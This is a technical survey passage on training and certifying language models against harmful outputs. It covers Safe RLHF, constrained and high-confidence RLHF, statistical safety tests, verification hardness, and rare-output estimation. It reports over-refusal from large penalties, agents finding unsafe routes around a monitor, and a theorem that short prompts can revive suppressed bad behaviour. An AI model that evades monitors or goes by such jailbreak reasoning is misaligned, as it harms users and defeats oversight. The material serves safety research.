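The developer fixes the weight $\nu$ before training. If it is too small, the model stays harmful, and if it is too large, the model refuses too much. The developer cannot tell from the value of $\nu$ how harmful the trained model will be.

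*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés. Aptitude runs from −3 to 3, and the program should not overrate one group of applicants relative to another. Ordinary regression produced a gap of 0.67 between the groups' average errors. Reducing the gap below 0.1 by penalizing it in training required a penalty weight of about 4.9, which the researchers could find only by trying many weights on far more data than a user would normally have. The limit of 0.1 is easier to choose than the weight because it is in the same units as the predictions.

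A constraint states such a limit directly:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d.$$

The usual way to solve this is to turn it into a problem without a constraint, called the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[J_R(\theta)-\lambda\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big)\Big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ works like a penalty weight, but training adjusts it. It rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls when the cost is below. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used the update

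$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k\exp\!\big(\alpha\lambda_k(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. In their last round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1, with $\alpha=0.04$ and $d=-3$. On their scale, harmless answers have costs below zero.

Suppose the average cost is 2, which is 5 above the limit. The first update gives $\lambda=e^{0.04\times1\times5}\approx1.22$. Suppose also that a prompt has two possible answers, a detailed one with reward 6 and cost 2, and a cautious one with reward 3 and cost −1. Training favours the answer with the higher value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. At $\lambda=1$ both score 4. At $\lambda=1.22$ the detailed answer scores 3.6 and the cautious one 4.2, so training favours the cautious one.

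Now suppose the average cost falls to −5, 2 below the limit. The second update gives $\lambda=1.22\times e^{0.04\times1.22\times(-2)}\approx1.11$. The cautious answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.66 to 0.32. If the cost stays below the limit, $\lambda$ keeps falling and helpfulness gets more weight.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues were the first to combine this kind of constraint with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They wanted every possible answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero, which would have met the first section's definition of a specification. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

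The data came from 70 trained annotators. They first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement between annotators to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

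The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and each $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank the answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the limit $d$ a meaning.

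Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Some of the evaluation prompts came from these searches, which had targeted earlier versions of the model, so the 2.45% does not measure how well the final model would withstand a new attack.

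They also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the judge, GPT-4, still preferred the models trained with an adjustable multiplier.

### Replacing the multiplier

The usual theory of multiplier updates guarantees that the constraint holds on average over the training run, but a developer releases only the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update with a guarantee for the final model.

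Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, removed the multiplier updates altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,J_C(\theta)-d\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one disappears once the model meets the limit, so the model gains nothing from further caution.

If $\lambda$ is large enough, the best model under this objective almost satisfies the constraint. Suppose rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. Breaking the limit can raise the average reward by at most $2R$, and the objective subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of excess cost, so the excess is at most $2R/\lambda$. The published theorem gives $R/\lambda$, which would be right if rewards could not be negative. With $R=10$, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 requires a weight of 200. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate weight by experiment.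 The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible model, so it does not certify the models they trained, despite the method's name. The constraint also applies only to an average.

Their criticism of the cost model in Safe RLHF may matter more. With five answers to a prompt, there are ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the ranking term still pushes one of their costs up, sometimes above zero. The cost model also seemed to react to alarming words. For example, one answer told a novelist that a character could not realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and the model rated it unsafe.

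Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on 2,500 answers labeled only as safe or unsafe. They compared it with the original cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The original classified 94 as safe. The new one classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. On answers to XSTest prompts, the original cost model scored 0.07 and the new one 0.91, while human verdicts scored 0.89. The original model's result is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. Part of the difference may come from how Pandit and colleagues converted the original model's scores into labels.

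In comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. The reported advantage on jailbreak prompts is much larger, with 106 safe answers out of 120 for CS-RLHF and 22 for Safe RLHF. But that test used the new cost model to judge safety, and the same model had guided the training of CS-RLHF.

### Constraining more than the average

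A low average can hide severe harm. If 99 answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 400, the average is −0.95, which satisfies a limit of zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore constrain the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. Let $Q_\theta(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the model's answers stay at or below, and let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ be the same for the model before this training. RAD requires

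$$\int_0^1 w(q)\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w$ let a developer give more importance to the most harmful answers. However, the formula counts only decreases in cost. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, a model would pass if costs fell by 12 over 99% of the distribution and rose by 500 over the worst 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee also requires that costs do not rise elsewhere in the distribution, and say that such increases usually shrink towards zero during training.

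The experiments tested RAD with seven sets of cost weights on a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the versions of RAD. The version that counted only the highest-cost answers reached 97%, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and was less helpful. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged this version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. A version with exponentially rising weights did better, with answers judged less harmful in 28% of comparisons and more harmful in 20%.

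Other researchers have applied the constraint in different settings. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses multipliers for models that process images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

### Algorithms that can return no model

All these methods return a model whether or not it meets the limit on new prompts. Thomas and colleagues proposed algorithms that may decline to return one. Let $D$ be the data, $a(D)$ the model that the algorithm returns, and $g$ a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the model breaks the limit. The algorithm must satisfy

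$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the random choice of data. With $\delta=0.05$, at most 5% of the datasets the developer might have collected would lead the algorithm to return a model that breaks the limit. The share of returned models that are unsafe can be higher than 5%, because the algorithm sometimes returns nothing. If every model it considers is unsafe, it might return nothing 95% of the time and a model the other 5%, and all of the models it returns would be unsafe.

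One experiment used a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes. The task was to improve a rule for insulin doses without making low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The new algorithm never proposed such a rule in 200 trials, and it could improve the original rule with one to five months of data.

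Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. **Split the data.** Set aside some prompts for the final test. In one experiment the researchers reserved 4,000.
2. **Select a candidate.** Train a model on the other prompts with a multiplier, but require the average cost plus a safety margin to stay below the limit. The margin is needed because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and the best one will look better there than on new prompts.
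3. **Run the safety test.** Let the candidate answer the $m$ reserved prompts and score the answers with the cost model. If $\bar C$ is their average cost and $s$ their standard deviation, compute the upper limit
$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$
where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $\delta$ and $m$.
4. **Return the model or nothing.** If the upper limit is no higher than the permitted average, return the candidate. Otherwise, report "no solution found".

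If the framework returns "no solution found", a developer can collect more data or keep the old model. The framework counts this result as safe by definition, but the old model may be worse than the candidate. Alpaca-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts in Safe RLHF.

The t-test assumes that the average cost of a sample is roughly normally distributed, which can be false when harm is rare and severe. A failure that affects one answer in 10,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in a sample of 4,000 answers, and the test then cannot account for it, however high its cost.

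Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with $\delta=0.1$ on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never returned an unsafe model. Even if the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test can reject an unsafe one. On a larger model, with a single run at each of five limits on the average, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The printed algorithm compares the upper confidence bound with zero even when the permitted average is below zero, so a program that followed it exactly would have been too lenient at the stricter limits.

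### Working through a safety test

The calculation is simplest when each answer either violates a rule or does not. Suppose a developer wants at most 2% of answers to be violations, and a judge finds 100 among 10,000 reserved prompts. The measured rate is $\hat p=1\%$, but the true rate might be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues give as an alternative to the t-test, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is no higher than

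$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $m=10{,}000$, the square root is 0.0122, so the limit is about 2.2% and the algorithm reports "no solution found".

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that violations are rare. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a limit of about 1.2%, so the same model would pass. The developer has to choose the method before seeing the results, since picking the more favourable one afterwards would weaken the guarantee.

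The difference between the exact limit and the one from Hoeffding's inequality is largest when the judge finds no violations. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in 3,000 prompts is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This chance falls to 5% at $p\approx0.1\%$, so the exact upper limit with 95% confidence is about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 2.2%. A rate of 0.1% would still allow a million failures in a billion similar requests.

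To halve the exact limit, the developer has to double the number of prompts, while Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many:

| Violation rate to rule out, with none found | Prompts needed, exact | Prompts needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 150 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

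Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 unsafe models, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even if each test uses new prompts. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 solves this but makes the test stricter. In the example with 100 violations, the limit from Hoeffding's inequality would rise from 2.2% to 2.7%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

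The test limits the average failure rate but not the robust loss. If one topic accounts for ten of the 10,000 prompts, the model could fail on all ten and raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A user who asks about that topic would get a harmful answer every time. A developer can test important topics separately, but each one needs its own sample of prompts.

The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model always fails on one style of request and never on others. If that style makes up 1% of the test prompts and later 20% of real ones, the failure rate rises from 1% to 20%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and leave such shifts in distribution to future work. An attacker changes the distribution on purpose, so even a very low limit on the failure rate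 for ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

Finally, the test relies on the cost model to identify violations. If the cost model misses half of them, a measured limit of 0.1% corresponds to a true limit of 0.2%. The developer can make this correction only by knowing how often the cost model misses violations by the particular language model being tested. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and testing, so training can favour harmful answers that the cost model fails to recognise, and the test would miss them too.

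A further problem with the cost model in HC-RLHF is that its zero point is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues left out the two terms that separate safe from unsafe answers in Safe RLHF and trained only on rankings. Rankings depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't show that most answers are harmless. Human judges could avoid both problems in the final test, and a few thousand answers are few enough for people to read.

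### The case for statistical tests

The main argument for these tests is that they work for a model of any size. They use only the model's answers, so the number of prompts needed is the same for a billion parameters as for a trillion. Interval and Lipschitz bounds are too loose for large transformers, and voting covers only limited changes to the prompt or the training data. Statistical tests seem to be the only method now available that can guarantee a limit on harmful answers in general for the largest models.

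Thomas and colleagues add that the developer only needs to recognise undesirable behaviour and choose an acceptable rate for it, without knowing the distribution of the data or how the model works. But they say the framework cannot prevent behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

Developers can also reduce some of the gaps by drawing test prompts from recent use and repeating the test as users' habits change, with a smaller $\delta$ each time. They do not need a learned cost model for a rule that a program can check, such as never sending private data to an unknown address. The remaining weakness is that an attacker can search for the prompts on which the model fails.

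The argument about model size rests more on mathematics than on experiments, since Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF only on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

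## What a general training method with guarantees would need

A training method that ruled out failures even under deliberate attack would produce a capable transformer and a proof that it meets its specification on every permitted input. Nobody has such a method. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks). They found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the requirements' meaning and the agent's usefulness.

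### Five requirements

A proof needs a specification that a program can check. Developers usually start with a rule in ordinary language, and the translation can go wrong. On one benchmark in the review, language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A verifier would accept a wrong translation as long as it was grammatical, and the proof would then apply to the wrong specification. Newer models may translate better, but somebody still has to check that the formula means the same thing as the rule.

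The bound on the robust loss has to be sound, and tight enough to rule out failures. The Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ for a language model was sound but too loose to certify anything except the original text. A proof can also be unsound if it treats a network's numbers as exact, as proofs often do, because computers round them and the order in which a large model's hardware adds them can vary between runs. Each rounding error is tiny, but a bound that allows for all of them combining in the worst possible way would grow as interval bounds do.

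Training needs a bound that falls steadily as the parameters improve. An exact verifier that outputs only yes or no doesn't provide one. It outputs "no" both for a network that fails on one input in a billion and for one that fails on half of them, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

For a chat model or an agent, the guarantee also has to hold for text of any length. If a proof limits the chance of a violation to one in a million per token, an agent that writes a million tokens could still have a 63% chance of at least one violation. Checking each step separately can also fail. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled customers' transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single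 study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of most findings in the field as very low.

Finally, the model has to keep most of its ability. The transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 lost almost half of its next-token accuracy, and even that bound was too loose to certify much.

### What the hardness results rule out

Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, including many that people have failed to solve quickly for decades.

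A small example shows why. Suppose an attacker can replace each word of a text with one synonym, and let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is replaced and 0 if not. A network can compute

$$1-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2-x_3),$$

which is 1 if the attacker replaces at least one of the three words and 0 otherwise. Using $1-x_i$ in place of $x_i$ tests whether a word is left alone. By adding up many such terms, the network can check whether a version of the text satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding out whether any version satisfies them all is the logic problem 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. A verifier that always gave the right answer would therefore solve 3-SAT. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard too, as Furuya and colleagues note.

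A stronger argument used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This would have implied the same for exact verification of networks like the one above. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Hardness results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support. NP-hardness still stands, and growth that is slower than exponential can still be far too fast. An algorithm that takes $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps for $n$ variables would take about $10^{30}$ steps for 1,000 variables.

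The NP-hardness of verification doesn't rule out training verifiable networks, because it is a worst-case result and a developer doesn't have to verify the hardest networks that anyone could build. Training on interval bounds already produces small classifiers that are easy to verify, and a sound verifier can return no answer in difficult cases. Nobody knows how to train a transformer that is both easy to verify and as capable as current models, though no theorem shows that this is impossible.

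### Bringing back a rare behaviour with a prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give a different argument for pessimism in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring back any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

They describe the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

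$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. But after a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad part becomes

$$\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}.$$

If the prompt is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, this weight can be close to 1 even when $\alpha$ is tiny. Suppose that each sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ by at least $\beta$ on average. Behaviour is scored from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good, and the bad part always has an average score of at most $\gamma$, which is below zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with

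$$\frac1\beta\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln4\Big)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

The length depends only on the logarithm of $\alpha$. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a behaviour with a weight of one in a billion takes about five sentences to bring back. Reducing the weight by another factor of a billion raises this to about nine. Sampling many answers and keeping the best-behaved one also helps little, since choosing among 1,000 answers adds only 1.4 sentences to the length.

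The theorem assumes that the bad part of the model stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt becomes. A nonzero chance of bad behaviour isn't enough. For example, a model might write a harmful sentence with probability one in a billion, whatever came before. The probability of $n$ harmful sentences in a row is then $10^{-9n}$. As $n$ grows, this soon becomes too small for the model to contain any fixed share of a part that keeps behaving badly. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, and no prompt makes it more harmful, because it has no persistent mode of bad behaviour for the context to switch on.

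Chat models seem to have such modes. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on agreeableness and on opposition to immigration. They could not extract the model's own bad part, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the negative version of each behaviour and used text from the copy as prompts. In the agreeableness test, the original model began behaving like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicted. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

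This is good evidence that a few sentences can change a chat model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the mixture, because a model that imitates its context would change in the same way without having a separate bad part. The behaviours were also milder than the ones developers most want to prevent. The researchers didn't test a model trained to recover after a harmful beginning, as in Adversarial Self-Distillation. Such training might make a bad mode less persistent.

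The same experiments on the model before safety training gave a value of $\beta$ about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring back. Their theorem covers only the next sentence after the prompt, and only models that run without other controls. It implies that a training method with guarantees must eliminate a persistent bad mode or stop prompts from reaching it, not just make the mode less likely.

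### Training a verifier alongside the model

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks together: a predictor that does the task, and a verifier that helps compute a bound on how badly the predictor can violate its specification. Training minimises a weighted sum of the predictor's ordinary loss and this bound.

One would not normally trust a neural network to judge whether another is safe. The method avoids this problem by using the verifier only to choose numbers in a formula that is valid for any choice. Suppose a layer turns the input $x$ into $z=h(x)$, and $v(z)$ measures the violation. Let $X$ be the set of permitted inputs and $Z$ a box that contains every value the layer can produce. Then for any vector $\lambda$,

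$$\max_{x\in X}v\big(h(x)\big)\;\le\;\max_{x\in X,\;z\in Z}\Big[v(z)+\lambda^\top\big(h(x)-z\big)\Big].$$

For every pair with $z=h(x)$, the extra term on the right is zero. The maximum also includes other pairs, which can only make it larger, so the right side is a valid upper bound. This bound is often easier to compute because $x$ and $z$ can be handled separately. The verifier network predicts $\lambda$, and if it predicts badly, the bound becomes loose but remains valid.

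This met two of the requirements because the bound was sound and the researchers could train on it. On handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, the method achieved the best verified robustness at the time and trained much faster than earlier methods. It also produced what the researchers believed to be the first verifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10. But all these networks were image classifiers. In a transformer, $h$ would contain products of queries and keys, so even the right side would be hard to compute exactly. DeepMind's later experiments on text used interval bound propagation, which needs no second network.

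### Short proofs from understanding a model

Bounds can be loose because the proof method doesn't use what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer solved its task, then used this knowledge to shorten a proof about its accuracy.

The model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no feed-forward part and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 such models, which had an average accuracy of 99.92%. The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

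There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers taken from the input, it must also be right on the input itself. This reduces the number of sequences to check from the fourth power of the vocabulary size to roughly its cube. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst about the remaining errors:

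| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. But it leaves up to 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, so it guarantees a level of average accuracy but doesn't prove that the model always meets the specification.

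The shortest proofs are weak because small errors compound. The matrix that determines the attention scores is nearly rank one, with one component about 600 times as large as the next. But it is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, better understanding alone would not give tight bounds for deep models.

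Later researchers applied the approach to transformers that do modular addition (where numbers wrap around as on a clock) and related tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying it to larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. The paper proposes building the proofs from crosscoders, networks that describe the activations of several layers with one shared set of features.

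Other work proves narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a mechanism found on one input persists for nearby inputs, in synthetic transformers with up to four layers. This result doesn't cover replacing one token with another, and the paper demonstrates a practical use on a model with 1,218 parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to check claims about a circuit, the part of a model that performs a particular task. It does not aim to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods based on proof and verification still work only on small models.

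### Estimating how likely a rare output is

When a proof isn't possible, a good estimate of a very small probability could still be useful. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to use such estimates in adversarial training. *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which a detector labels the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The scheme searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them as unlikely as possible. Estimating that probability by random sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare.

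The post gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Observing it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied. The result is an estimate and not a bound, because it depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

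Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this kind of estimation on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice when the input came from a known distribution, for probabilities as low as one in a billion. One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for having searched. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $p'(x)$ is its probability under the search, the correction is

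$$\Pr(\text{token }t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p'}\Big[\mathbf 1\{M(x)=t\}\,\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}\Big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's top choice. Another method collects activations from inside the model, splits each into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 10,000 activations it gets 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which real activations often violate.

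Importance sampling did better than recombining activations, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate would generalise adversarial training. An estimate based on activations could reveal a risk even if no search had found an input that causes it. However, they considered only single-token outputs, and most harmful behaviour spans many tokens.

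For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that makes the model choose the token, so it estimates the probability as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reduces this problem by approaching the rare event in stages. The method starts with many typical activations, keeps those that bring the model closest to choosing the token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of $10^{-9}$.

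When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier activation-based method in one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a developer worried about catastrophes. Both methods rely on an approximate description of typical activations, so neither guarantees that the true probability is no higher than the estimate.

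Another approach is to avoid sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates a network's average output from its parameters by tracking an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate, with an error below 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation. The researchers also trained one network on such estimates, although ordinary training worked at least as well.

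These networks had no attention, and their parameters were random. Training creates patterns that the calculation doesn't track, and AIcrowd, which runs a contest on this problem with the Alignment Research Center, notes that the methods also break down as networks get deeper. Progress on trained networks has been slow. *AlgZoo*, the centre's collection of tiny trained models, says that merely matching random sampling on a model with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

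### A guarantee about training itself

A different kind of theorem guarantees that training produces a robust model, so nobody has to verify the model afterward. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax.

The model gets $N$ labelled examples and has to classify a new point. The points of each class are normally distributed around a centre, and the two centres lie opposite each other. Each task rotates the data randomly, so the model has to infer the rotation from the examples. An attacker can move the new point by a limited distance but cannot change the examples. Training uses $T$ such tasks.

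No classifier can be perfect here, because the classes overlap and the attacker can push some points across any boundary. The theorem compares the model's error under attack with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. If training finds the best parameters for the adversarial loss, the difference on a new task is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

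With enough tasks and examples, adversarial training is therefore as good as possible. Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited data, except in especially simple cases. The model needs at least $r$ layers. For independent features, $r$ is the number of different variances among the features that help tell the classes apart.

The best classifier shows why ordinary training fails. If feature $i$ has average size $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, and the features are independent, its weight should be

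$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's strength. Take a strong but noisy feature with $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=1$, and a weak but very reliable one with $\mu=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$. Without an attacker, the weights are 1 and 10, so each feature adds 1 to the score on average, but the score is ten times as sensitive to a change in the weak feature. An attacker who lowers the weak feature by 0.35 changes its average contribution from 1 to −2.5, which outweighs the strong feature. For that attacker $\tau$ is about 0.5, and the weights become 0.67 and 0.20.

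In an experiment with 100 features, a ten-layer model trained adversarially came very close to the lowest possible error, while one with ordinary training stayed far from it. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention to tell apart pairs of image classes that they had not seen in training:

| Data | Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
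| | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The theorem doesn't cover these models, but adversarial training clearly helped them on new tasks, though it lowered their ordinary accuracy somewhat. Kumano proves that this loss of accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. Robust classification can also need more examples in the prompt. Ordinary classification needs one example, while the number robust classification needs to come equally close to the best possible error grows with the square root of the number of features.

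The main theorem assumes that training finds the best parameters, which Kumano proves for gradual training only in two-layer models where a single matrix changes. All the tasks share the same averages and variances apart from the rotation, while requests to a chat model have no such common structure. The guarantee is relative to the best possible classifier, so it permits frequent errors when the attacker is strong.

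### Proving properties of what a model produces

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a proof people can check. The framework doesn't require a proof about a model's weights. In one version, a large language model writes a program or a simple control rule, along with a proof that it is safe. A small, trusted program then checks the proof and rejects the output if any step is wrong.

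Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and it doesn't require understanding how the language model works. A correct checker would reject a false proof from any model, including one with harmful goals. Loose bounds for transformers therefore no longer matter, but the guarantee still depends on the specification and the world model. For example, a proof that an insulin pump never gives a dangerous dose can fail in practice if it describes the patient's body inaccurately.

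Critics object that this would be hopelessly uncompetitive if developers had to apply it to every potentially dangerous use. Much of what people want from AI, such as medical advice, negotiation or scientific research, has no formal specification, and a company that let its model act directly would move much faster. Supporters reply that a system that cannot prove its actions safe should not act in dangerous settings at all. This is a reasonable rule for a power station, but companies would probably follow it only if governments required them to, so the critics are largely right about competition.

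Recent progress has weakened the part of the objection about how much work verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after first fixing bugs. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

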